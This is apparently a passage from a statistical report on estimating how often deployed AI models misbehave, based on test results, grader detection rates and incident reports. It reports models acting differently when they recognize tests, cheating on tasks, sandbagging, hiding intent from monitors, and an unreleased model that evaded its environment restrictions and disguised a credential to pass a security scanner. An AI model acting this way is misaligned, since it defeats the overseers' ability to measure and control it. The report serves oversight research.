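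| Release | Simulation | Previous field rate | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The old rate was a poor forecast for GPT-5.1 because several behaviors became two to four times as common, and extremism about 18 times. The starting rate for extremism is doubtful, though. The published 0.1 per 100,000 can't come from the stated 200,000 conversations, because one event in that many would be 0.5 per 100,000. The mix was never the best or the worst forecast, which is a modest argument for including the old rate when a developer can't tell in advance whether a new model will behave very differently.

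### From Challenging Prompts to deployment

The Challenging Prompts give a much smaller factor with a wider spread. Seven of the nine categories had at least one failure for GPT-5.4:

| Behavior | Test rate | Field rate per 100,000 | Transfer factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 1/61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 1/146 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 1/182 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 1/276 |
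| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 1/331 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 1/351 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1/1,234 |

The average factor is about 1/250, and the standard deviation of the log factors is 0.93. The 95% range for a new category is about 1/2,800 to 1/22. With a test rate of 5%, such a category would have 1.8 to 220 cases per 100,000 replies, a range too wide to be of much use for decisions. Leaving out the two categories with no failures also biases the average downward, because their factors are probably large.

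OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but it can again be roughly estimated from the scores. Every score for graphic violence in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards is a multiple of 1/65, and every score for extremism is a multiple of 1/53. The sets therefore probably had about 65 and 53 prompts, and GPT-5.4's 16.9% for violence would be 11 failures. The scores for non-violent wrongdoing fit a set of 300 prompts. If all seven sets had 300 prompts, removing the counting error would reduce the spread from 0.93 to 0.87. If they all had 65, it would fall to about 0.67.

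The factor varies between models even for a single behavior. For hate, it was 0.0010 in GPT-5, 0.0024 in GPT-5.1, 0.0085 in GPT-5.2 and 0.0068 in GPT-5.4. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the test rate fell by a factor of 7.6 but the field rate by only 2.1. Some of this variation comes from the test itself. With the scores that OpenAI restated in the GPT-5.5 card, the factor is 0.0020 for GPT-5.1, 0.0024 for GPT-5.2 and 0.0068 for GPT-5.4, so it rises with each model instead of peaking at GPT-5.2.

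The seven categories and four releases make 28 pairs, enough for a rough split of the variance. The table compares this split with the one for the simulation.

| Standard deviation of the log factor | Challenging Prompts | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Between behaviors | 0.95 | 0 |
| Between releases | 0.35 | 0 |
| Interaction and counting error | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Most of the variance for the Challenging Prompts lies between behaviors, as one would expect if the team had searched harder for difficult prompts in some categories than in others. Earlier measurements of a behavior therefore help forecast its rate in a new model. If the average and the behavior-specific component were known exactly, a new model's field rate would lie within a factor of 3.5 of the forecast with 95% probability, compared with 9.3 for a behavior that the developer had never measured. For the simulation, the factor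 is 2.9 in both cases.

### Separate lines and pooled lines

Williams and colleagues fitted separate lines to the three earlier models and used them to forecast 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000, far below the field rate of 11.4.

GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the tests in this category. The geometric mean of those rates is 11.3%, and that of the corresponding field rates is 21.3 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 had no failures, which gives an estimated rate of 0.17% under the Jeffreys prior for a test of 300 prompts. That is 68 times lower than the mean, while the rates used to fit the line differ by a factor of only 2.1. The line's slope is 0.80, so the forecast is 21.3 / 68^0.80, or 0.7 per 100,000.

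Fitting two coefficients to three points leaves one degree of freedom to estimate the error. The standard error of the slope is about 0.85, so a slope of 0.80 is hardly distinguishable from zero. Over a 68-fold drop, the forecast would be 21.3 with a slope of zero and 0.3 with a slope of 1, which is a constant transfer factor.

A hierarchical model estimates the slopes together. In the eight categories with failures on the test, the common slope is 0.23, with a standard error of 0.16. Giving each category its own slope improves the fit by less than expected from chance, so the estimated spread of the slopes is zero and the model pools them completely. It hardly pools the intercepts, giving each category's own intercept about 93% of the weight, because the behaviors differ in how common they are.

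For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast becomes 21.3 / 68^0.23, or 8.1 per 100,000, which is within a factor of 1.4 of the actual rate. The 95% range, from 1.4 to 46, is wide because the forecast still extrapolates far beyond the earlier test rates.

Extremism is a harder case. None of the earlier models failed on this test, so their smoothed rates are all ½ / (n + 1) and can differ only if the number of graded prompts differed. If all three rates had been equal, the line would have had no defined slope. A flat line would have forecast about 0.6 per 100,000, the average of the earlier field rates. The published forecast of 0.1 therefore probably reflects small changes in the size of the test, which have nothing to do with extremism. Pooling raises the forecast to about 0.7, still well below the field rate of 4.6, because data from the other categories could not show that extremism was about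 to become five times as common.

Pooling also raises the forecast for sexual content from 53.9 to 66, because the slope is no longer negative. The actual rate was 110.2. The other six forecasts change by less than 10%.

Over the nine categories, the root-mean-square error falls from a factor of 5.2 with separate lines to 2.1 with pooled ones, mainly because pooling prevents two absurd forecasts. But repeating GPT-5.2's field rates as the forecast does slightly better, with an error of 1.9, and the simulation's error is 1.7. Once the analyst knows a category's usual field rate, its score on the Challenging Prompts adds little to the forecast.

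The common slope of 0.23 is almost five standard errors below the slope of 1 that the basic model assumes. At 0.23, a tenfold drop in the test rate goes with only a 1.7-fold drop in the field rate. The true slope is probably higher, because noise in the test rates flattens the estimate, especially where a rate depends on one or two failures. For these prompts, an analyst should still estimate the slope instead of fixing it at 1.

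The earlier test scores were also less reliable than they appeared. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI revised the failure rates for non-violent wrongdoing from 16.3% to 1.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 7.7% to 0.7% for GPT-5.2. This changes GPT-5.2's transfer factor from about 1/580 to 1/53. With the revised rates and the same common slope, the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been 12 per 100,000, which is almost exactly right, but OpenAI published those rates seven weeks after it released GPT-5.4.

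## What can change the ratio after it has been measured

Revised test scores can change a transfer factor. It can also go out of date because a new model recognizes more of its tests, graders catch a different share of the misbehavior, or the model starts doing something that no test covers. Multipliers and worked examples without a named source were calculated for this report.

### Recognized tests

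Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at a rate u in the rest, the laboratory rate is

p = (1 − a) u

The field rate q does not depend on a, so the transfer factor is

q / p = (q / u) × 1 / (1 − a)

When the model recognizes half of its tests, the factor is twice what it would be without recognition. At 90% recognition it is ten times as large, and at 99% it is a hundred times as large. If recognition rises from 90% to 99% between two releases, the laboratory rate falls tenfold and the new model looks much safer, but the field rate is unchanged. A developer who applied the old factor would forecast a tenth of the true field rate.

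Few models behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test. Let k be the misbehavior rate in recognized tests divided by the rate in unrecognized ones. The laboratory rate is then (1 − a + ak) u, and recognition multiplies the factor by 1 / (1 − a + ak):

| Share of tests recognized | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.9 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
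| 0.99 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.11 | 0.50 |

If k is below 1, the multiplier cannot exceed 1/k, however many tests the model recognizes. If k is above 1, the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, and the multiplier shrinks. Knowing k is therefore at least as important to a developer as knowing a, but most published figures are about a.

### How often models recognize tests

Williams and colleagues used several methods to measure how well GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. In one, they gave a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. For each group of traditional tests, the copy classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified came largely from users who were trying out the model or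 wanted help with schoolwork.

If a were 0.989 and k were 0, the transfer factor would be 91 times its value without recognition. But this experiment measured what the model can infer when asked, which may be more than it considers during a task. The team searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real traffic. At 26.8%, the multiplier is at most 1.4. A broader measure, which counted any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model, gave 62% to 76%, for a multiplier of up to 4.2. The multiplier therefore depends far more on how recognition is defined than on sampling error.

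For deployment simulation, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic, so recognition should distort its results much less.

A model may also recognize a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this unstated recognition in the internal activations of six open-weight models. Given one benchmark prompt and one real user prompt, a simple linear classifier could tell which was which more than 70% of the time in every model. But when the models answered questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. The prompts that the classifier rated most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign, so a developer can't estimate one measure from the other. Neither measure gives k, since a model can represent the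 difference between a test and real use without acting on it.

### What changes when the belief changes

To estimate k, researchers have to change what a model believes about being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an early attempt. The company gave the model 100 scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in more than 80 of them and misbehaved in none.

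Anthropic then weakened 14 directions in the model's internal activations that seemed related to recognizing tests or fiction. Each change made the model mention tests less often. Most left the misbehavior rate at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the largest increase was to 8% or 9%. Weakening ten random directions produced no misbehavior, which suggests the increases did not come from disturbing the model in general.

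These results fit the simple formula. If the misbehavior rate were 8.5% in unrecognized tests and the model recognized 80% of tests, we would expect 1.7 cases in 100, with an 18% chance of seeing none. But the 8.5% is the largest of 14 results, so it is probably too high. We also can't estimate k from this experiment, because zero cases in 100 is compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the same intervention raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, where the model had mentioned tests only 10% of the time, misbehavior stayed at zero. Even with the strongest intervention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that recognizing tests explains only part of the model's good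 behavior. It adds that this need not involve strategic deception, because recognizing a test might remind the model of its principles.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

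If the models suspected nothing without the line and believed it when they saw it, k fell from 0.93 for Fable 5.1 to 0.21 for Fable 5.2. In a test that both models always recognize, a transfer factor learned from Fable 5.1 would underestimate Fable 5.2's field rate by a factor of 4.5. If Fable 5.2 sometimes suspected a test even without the line, its true k is even lower. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task, but it shows why a developer should measure k again for each release.

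Results on other tasks suggest the same thing. On peralice's unfinished benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5 overall. Its lower cheating rate on the benchmark may therefore reflect how well it spots traps.

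Developers rarely publish k. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, gives the share of audit transcripts in which the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this share rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, but that the card gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. If every such choice turned misbehavior into good behavior, this rise would increase the transfer factor by only 14%. The change in k that peralice's figures suggest would have a much larger effect.

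### Evidence that recognition matters little, or works the other way

Some experiments found no sign that models hide misbehavior when they recognize a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used activation changes like Anthropic's to suppress test awareness in two models, and neither became more biased toward preserving itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the most test awareness in the study (42.6%) and had a low bias score, but the researchers couldn't alter its activations, so they couldn't tell whether it behaved well only because it recognized the test.

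Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested much more often than its predecessors and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. But the company describes the effects on behavior so far as "only modest". In the formula, a is high and k is close to 1.

OpenAI's o3 is harder to fit into the formula. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stretch of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. With k = 0, such a rise would reduce the laboratory rate by about a fifth, but in the environments that OpenAI examined closely, misbehavior fluctuated or stayed high. In one test of whether the model underperforms on purpose, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5%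 to 54.5% and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8% between the end of this training and the released model.

The results may be mixed partly because models form different beliefs about what a test rewards. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sorted the suspicions of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B into two groups. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it suspected a test of its boundaries. When the researchers inserted such suspicions into replies that had shown no awareness, 10 of the 11 moved compliance in the expected direction. For harmful requests, suspecting an instruction-following test would give a k above 1, and suspecting a boundary test would give a k below 1. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*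 (2025) had already found that the effect of test awareness on safety differs between models.

The evidence does not support a standard correction for a model recognizing that it is being tested. A developer could run the same test with and without a statement that it is a test, estimate k for each release, and widen the prior on the release part of the log factor when k has changed. This would take little effort compared with collecting field data, but it would miss cases where the model recognizes the test in both versions.

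### Detection and the transfer factor

A developer never sees the field rate itself. If graders catch a share d of the misbehavior and wrongly flag a share f of acceptable replies, the recorded field rate is

r = dq + f (1 − q)

When misbehavior is rare, the share of replies that graders flag is close to dq + f, where q is the true rate of misbehavior, d is the fraction of it that graders detect, and f is the fraction of acceptable replies they wrongly flag. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and graders wrongly flag 10 per 100,000 acceptable replies, about half of the flags are false even with perfect detection. People can remove false flags by reading the flagged replies, as OpenAI did before reporting that about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns in one sample contained reasoning about oversight. This doesn't recover the cases that graders missed.

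With false alarms removed, the field rate is the transfer factor times p, so the recorded rate is d × factor × p. The counts determine only the product of d and the factor. For a laboratory rate of 5%, these three combinations predict exactly the same data:

| Detection probability | Transfer factor | True field rate per 100,000 | Recorded rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.002 | 10 | 10 |
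| 0.5 | 0.004 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 | 10 |

More traffic or more pairs can't separate δ from d, because the model estimates only the sum δ + log d on the log scale. Any division between the two comes from the prior. If d also varies between behaviors, the estimated spread τ includes that variation. With a true spread of 0.5 in the factors and an independent spread of 0.4 in log d, the developer would estimate τ as 0.64. Laboratory evidence would then appear to be worth at most 2.4 field events instead of four.

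This matters for estimating how much harm users experience and for comparing behaviors that are easy to detect with behaviors that are not. It doesn't affect forecasts of how many cases the graders will record, as long as d stays the same.

### What an audit adds

An audit of unflagged replies can be used to estimate the detection probability d, the share of misbehavior cases that graders flag. Suppose graders flag 100 of a million replies and reviewers confirm 80. The reviewers then read 100,000 of the unflagged replies and find two more cases. That suggests graders missed about 20 cases, so d is about 80 / 100 = 0.8. But because the audit found only two cases, the number missed could be from 2 to 72, and d could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 0.97.

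A second, independent detection method can also estimate the graders' detection probability, with less reading. If it finds 30 cases and the graders had flagged 24 of them, the graders' detection probability is about 24 / 30, again 0.8. (Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in a second catch are marked.) The estimate is too high if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases.

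User reactions are a possible second source. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then for anything the assistant had done to cause it. This method can find problems that nobody has written a grading prompt for. In one case, the assistant misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted the user's data. The misreading became clear only when the user complained.

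But a worsening mood is a weak signal of misbehavior. Conversations where the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. If they made up 10% of traffic, they would contain only about a fifth of the violations. Reviewers who read only those conversations would miss the rest, including most harm that users welcomed or did not notice.

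The detection probability can also change between releases. Sheahan found that newer judge models were better at finding misalignment in a set of conversations that human experts had labeled, so a developer who upgrades its graders may record more misbehavior from the same model. Detection can also become less likely. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

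If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the recorded field rate halves, just as it would if the model misbehaved half as often. Repeating the audit after each release, using the new model's own replies, would distinguish the two cases.

An audit of stored conversations can't detect misbehavior in conversations the developer doesn't keep. OpenAI raises the possibility that a model behaves well mainly when it expects someone to check. If a developer can sample 80% of use and the model misbehaves four times as often in the rest, the sample contains only half of the misbehavior, and even a perfect audit of it would not reveal the higher rate in the rest. OpenAI found no sign that its models could recognize their deployment environment in the cases it confirmed, so the problem remains hypothetical.

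### Reports without a count of uses

Companies and users often report single incidents without saying how much use produced them. The expected number of reports is

number of uses × field rate × probability that someone notices and reports a case

Ten reports could come from ten million uses if the model misbehaves once per million uses and people report every case. They could also come from 100,000 uses if it misbehaves once per thousand uses and people report 10% of cases. Reports may also rise only because more people are using the model or looking for failures.

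Incident reports can still give a lower limit on the true rate. If a developer knows that a model has had at most ten million uses, ten confirmed incidents imply a rate of about one per million or more, because any unreported incidents would only raise it. Allowing for chance, the 95% lower limit is about half that. Setting an upper limit also requires knowing the probability that an incident is detected.

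Researchers can also use reports to compare two behaviors in the same traffic, because the unknown number of uses cancels out. This works only if people are equally likely to report both, which is doubtful when one behavior annoys users and the other pleases them.

A company should not look worst because it was the first to publish an incident. If it also published a count of uses, readers could compare its rate with those of other companies. Anthropic gives something close to this for Mythos 5.1, reporting that internal monitoring caught certain unauthorized workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or 10 per 100,000. This is an upper bound on the recorded rate, and an audit of the monitor would be enough to put an upper bound on the true rate.

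### Failures that no test looked for

The most serious problem for a transfer factor is a behavior that nobody wrote prompts to test, because the developer then has no laboratory rate to multiply. Even a test with no failures gives the developer an upper limit to multiply by the factor. If a model fails none of 300 relevant prompts, its laboratory rate is probably below 1%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that behaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. The model could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees access to it in the first half of 2026, then paused access after the behavior appeared. In one incident, a user had told the model to share its results only on an internal channel. The model kept trying for an hour to get around the restrictions on its working environment, found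 a way, and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

If a failure takes at least an hour of persistent work, running more ten-minute tests will not reveal it. Ten thousand such tests would produce no cases, and the rule of three would then put the rate below 3 in 10,000. That bound is correct for ten-minute tasks but does not limit the rate on day-long ones.

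Monitoring had a similar gap. In another incident, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, then tried to use it to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that checks one action at a time may detect most forbidden actions but almost no forbidden sequences.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It reports no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access. Without the number of tasks, we again cannot calculate an upper limit on the rate.

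The new tests provide a laboratory rate for a behavior that had none, but training against them can change the transfer factor. If training reduces failures on the tests tenfold and failures in real use only twofold, the factor becomes five times as large. OpenAI says that improvement on these tests led to safer behavior in real use, but gives no figures for either improvement. A developer could keep some incident-based tests out of training and estimate the factor from those.

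Incidents can also arise from the tests themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. That seems a reasonable way to use such incidents, since they show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

To calculate even a laboratory rate from such incidents, an analyst would need to know how many evaluations gave a model a similar opportunity. That rate might not apply to ordinary use. If a model took more risks in a hacking exercise because it believed nothing there was real, k would be above 1.

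A hierarchical model could include a separate term for new kinds of failure:

total field rate = sum of (transfer factor × laboratory rate) over tested behaviors + rate of untested behaviors

The pairs provide no information about the last term, though past surprises provide a little. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the three releases after GPT-5. One new kind in three releases is compatible with a true rate between about one per hundred releases and almost two per release.

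A developer with a large collection of incidents can do somewhat better with the Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula for the chance of seeing something new. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 500 incidents include five kinds that occurred only once, about 1% of future incidents should be of kinds not yet seen. The formula assumes that future use resembles past use, so it would not have helped with the long-running model. Developers have the least basis for a forecast when they give a model new tools or much more time.

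### Whether tests of a model can establish how a product behaves

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a more general argument. They write deployed behavior as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software around it (such as its instructions, memory and tools) and C is the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. If S and C can vary, tests of M alone cannot determine B.

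For example, a hospital could build a medical adviser in two ways from the same model. One version passes a question about a drug interaction directly to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it answers. The two products behave differently, but any test of the bare model gives them the same score.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three leading models under four sets of surrounding instructions. Instructions meant to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score for supporting such checks but had no measurable effect on another. A developer therefore can't estimate the effect of S once and apply it to every model. In the hierarchical model, part of this effect belongs in the interaction term, which the developer has to estimate again for each release.

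The argument is sound, but its conclusion is limited, as the word "alone" in the title suggests. Developers already measure deployed systems. OpenAI's field rates come from ChatGPT, with its real instructions, tools and users, and Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A transfer factor learned from such data includes the effects of S and C, even though nobody has separated them.

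The factor cannot be applied to the same model in a different product. OpenAI's published field rates exclude companies that use its models through the API, so a hospital that built its adviser that way would need its own field counts.

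## How conclusions change with assumptions about the link

Suppose a developer simulates 200,000 replies from an unreleased model and graders find 20 cases of some behavior, a laboratory rate of 10 per 100,000. Suppose also that in earlier releases, field rates were on average 1.5 times the laboratory rates. The developer wants to claim that the field rate will be below 100 per 100,000, but only if the probability that the claim is false is at most 5%. This means the one-sided 95% upper limit on the field rate must be below 100 per 100,000. Results without a named source are new calculations.

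The forecast is 10 × 1.5 = 15 per 100,000. On the log scale, its variance is 1/20 from the laboratory count plus τ², so the upper limit is

15 × exp(1.645 × √(0.05 + τ²))

| τ | Median field rate | Mean field rate | 95% upper limit | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 16 | 25 | Below 1 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 15 | 17 | 37 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 15 | 21 | 59 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 15 | 47 | 182 | 11% |

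The median stays at 15 in all four cases because τ spreads the forecast equally in both directions on the log scale. A developer who published only this best estimate would report the same number each time, although the claim fails in the last case. The mean rises with τ, which matters for anyone estimating total harm. At τ = 1.5, the mean is three times the median.

### Changing one assumption at a time

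The next table starts from τ = 0.5 and changes the other assumptions separately, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Median | 95% upper limit | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ known to be 0.5 | 15 | 37 | 0.03% |
| τ estimated from three pairs, half-normal prior with scale 0.5 | 15 | 48 | 0.9% |
| The same, scale 1 | 15 | 72 | 3% |
| The same, scale 2 | 15 | 120 | 6% |
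| Heavy-tailed distribution of factors | 15 | 51 | 1.7% |
| Slope of 0.8 | 24 | 57 | 0.3% |
| Slope of 0.5 | 47 | 110 | 7% |
| 10% chance that laboratory and field are unrelated | 15 | 47 | 2.5% |
| 20% chance that they are unrelated | 15 | 101 | 5.0% |
| Detection probability of 0.5 | 30 | 74 | 1.4% |
| τ = 0.8, 10% chance of "unrelated" and detection of 0.5 | 29 | 140 | 9% |

The three rows for estimated τ assume three well-measured pairs whose log factors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The data are the same in each row, but the claim passes with a prior scale of 1 and fails with a scale of 2. Röver and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical meta-analysis. When they raised the scale from 0.25 to 1, the estimated average effect moved only from −1.11 to −1.22, but the 95% range for a new study widened from [−1.92, −0.36] to [−3.34, 0.48], which includes 0 (no effect). For log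 odds ratios, *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) suggests a scale of 1 if a very large spread is possible.

The heavy-tailed row replaces the normal distribution of log factors with a t distribution that has 3 degrees of freedom and the same scale of 0.5. The 95% upper limit rises by only about 40%, but the probability that the claim is false rises about 60-fold, so a developer who checks only the limit would miss most of the effect.

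The slope rows assume that the earlier behaviors averaged 100 per 100,000 in the laboratory, so they extrapolate over a tenfold gap. In the GPT-5.4 simulation, the typical rate was about 18 per 100,000. With that rate instead, a slope of 0.8 would raise the forecast only from 15 to 17.

For the "unrelated" rows, the field rate comes from a log-uniform prior between 1 per million and 1 per 100. A quarter of that prior lies above the claimed limit, so each 10% chance of "unrelated" adds about 2.5 percentage points to the probability that the claim is false. If the range extended to 1 per 10, each 10% chance would add 4 points. The result therefore depends on both the weight given to "unrelated" and the range, which the developer chose.

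If graders catch only half of the misbehavior in deployment, the true deployment rate is twice the recorded one. This holds even if the simulation graders miss the same half, because the factor of 1.5 is then correct but the laboratory rate is too low.

The claim holds under each of the three changes in the last row separately, but combining them raises the probability that it is false to 9%. Testing assumptions only one at a time can make a conclusion look safer than it is.

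### When field data take over

Suppose the developer releases the model to a small group and sees no cases. The table shows the 95% upper limit on the rate per 100,000 as use accumulates, assuming perfect detection.

| Assumption | Before release | 2,000 uses | 20,000 uses | 200,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 37 | 32 | 17 | 4.6 |
| τ = 0.8 | 59 | 41 | 15 | 3.1 |
| τ = 1.5 | 182 | 50 | 11 | 1.8 |
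| τ = 0.5, 20% chance of "unrelated" | 101 | 33 | 15 | 0.9 |
| No laboratory evidence (rule of three) | – | 150 | 15 | 1.5 |

After 2,000 uses, the claim passes under all four sets of assumptions. The field data alone would not yet support it, but they would by 20,000 uses. The assumptions still affect the estimated rate but no longer change the decision.

The order of the limits also reverses. A τ of 0.5 gives the lowest limit before release and the highest after 200,000 uses, because it keeps pulling the estimate toward 15. At that rate, the developer should have seen 30 cases in those 200,000 uses. By then, the mixture gives the laboratory forecast almost no weight.

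Laboratory evidence can save little time here, because 3,000 uses without a case of misbehavior would be enough on their own. Observing that many uses takes less than two hours at the pace of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sample.

If a single case occurred in the first 2,000 uses, the assumptions would again lead to different conclusions. The probability that the claim is false would be 0.03% with τ = 0.5, 1.5% with a 20% chance of "unrelated", and 6% with τ = 1.5.

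### Tipping points

Instead of defending a value for each assumption, the developer can ask how far it must move before the decision changes. *NP-LEAP* (2026) notes that such tipping-point analyses have become common when drug companies borrow outside data in submissions to regulators. For the worked decision, they give:

| Quantity | Starting value | Claim fails at, if τ = 0.5 | Claim fails at, if τ = 0.8 |
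|---|---|---|---|
| Average factor | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Chance of "unrelated" | 0 | 20% | 16% |
| Detection probability | 1 | 37% | 59% |

With the other assumptions at their starting values, the claim fails once τ reaches 1.13. The spread for GPT-5.4 was about 0.75 with calculator hacking included, which is below that threshold but not by a large margin.

If the laboratory rate is exactly 10 per 100,000, the claim is false when the behavior's own factor is 10 or more. If we allow for error in the count of 20, a factor of 6.9 could be enough to make it false. Among the 20 behaviors of GPT-5.4, only calculator hacking had a factor above either threshold. Extremism had the next-largest factor, 3.5.

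A developer can sometimes rule out one cause of such a factor. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) covers systems such as nuclear protection software, where some kinds of demand may be more common in operation than in testing. If the failure rate for each kind stays the same, the overall rate can rise by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio of a kind's share in operation to its share in testing. In the paper's example, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Six of those tests, or 0.2%, covered the rarest kind of demand. If that kind could make up 10.2% of demands in operation, the bound rises by a factor of 51.

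By the same reasoning, a change in what users ask cannot raise the misbehavior rate tenfold unless some kind of conversation becomes at least ten times as common as in the simulation. The bound does not cover errors from an unrealistic simulation environment, which caused most of the large errors for GPT-5.4. It can show where more testing would help. In the nuclear example, 300 extra tests of the rarest demand reduced the worst-case bound to about 2.2 in 1,000.

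Medical statisticians vary different quantities to test whether a conclusion holds. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) shifts the outside data and reports the smallest shift that changes any conclusion. *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) varies the scale of a half-normal prior that controls how much a lymphoma trial borrows. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compares two methods whose prior weights mean different things, so it expresses the tipping point as the posterior weight on the borrowed data. On that scale, the two methods have similar tipping points, 0.476 and 0.480.

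A tipping-point analysis gives no new estimate of the field rate, so it doesn't widen any interval. Someone still has to judge whether the tipping value is plausible. A tipping value such as a factor of 10 is easier to discuss than a prior for τ, but with few pairs of suite and field rates, that judgment may be just as uncertain.

### Using a range of priors

Imprecise probability means calculating with a set of priors and reporting the range of answers. In the worked decision, the developer might accept any average factor from 1 to 2 and any τ from 0.2 to 0.8. The 95% upper limit then lies between 16 and 78 per 100,000, and the probability that the claim is false is at most 2.6%. The claim passes under every prior in the set. If the set also included a τ of 1.5, the limit could be as high as 242 per 100,000, and the claim would fail under some priors.

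Averaging over the priors would instead give one limit inside the range. The range doesn't imply that a limit of 40 is more likely to be right than a limit of 78. A cautious developer would use 78, about twice the limit at the starting values.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used imprecise probability in HIP-LLM, their 2025 model for estimating a language model's reliability from benchmarks. An assessor might believe, for example, that a language model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and hold that belief about as strongly as 30 to 100 observations would justify. HIP-LLM converts these beliefs into ranges for the prior parameters, fits the hierarchical model for many combinations of values in those ranges, and reports the lower and upper bounds of the results.

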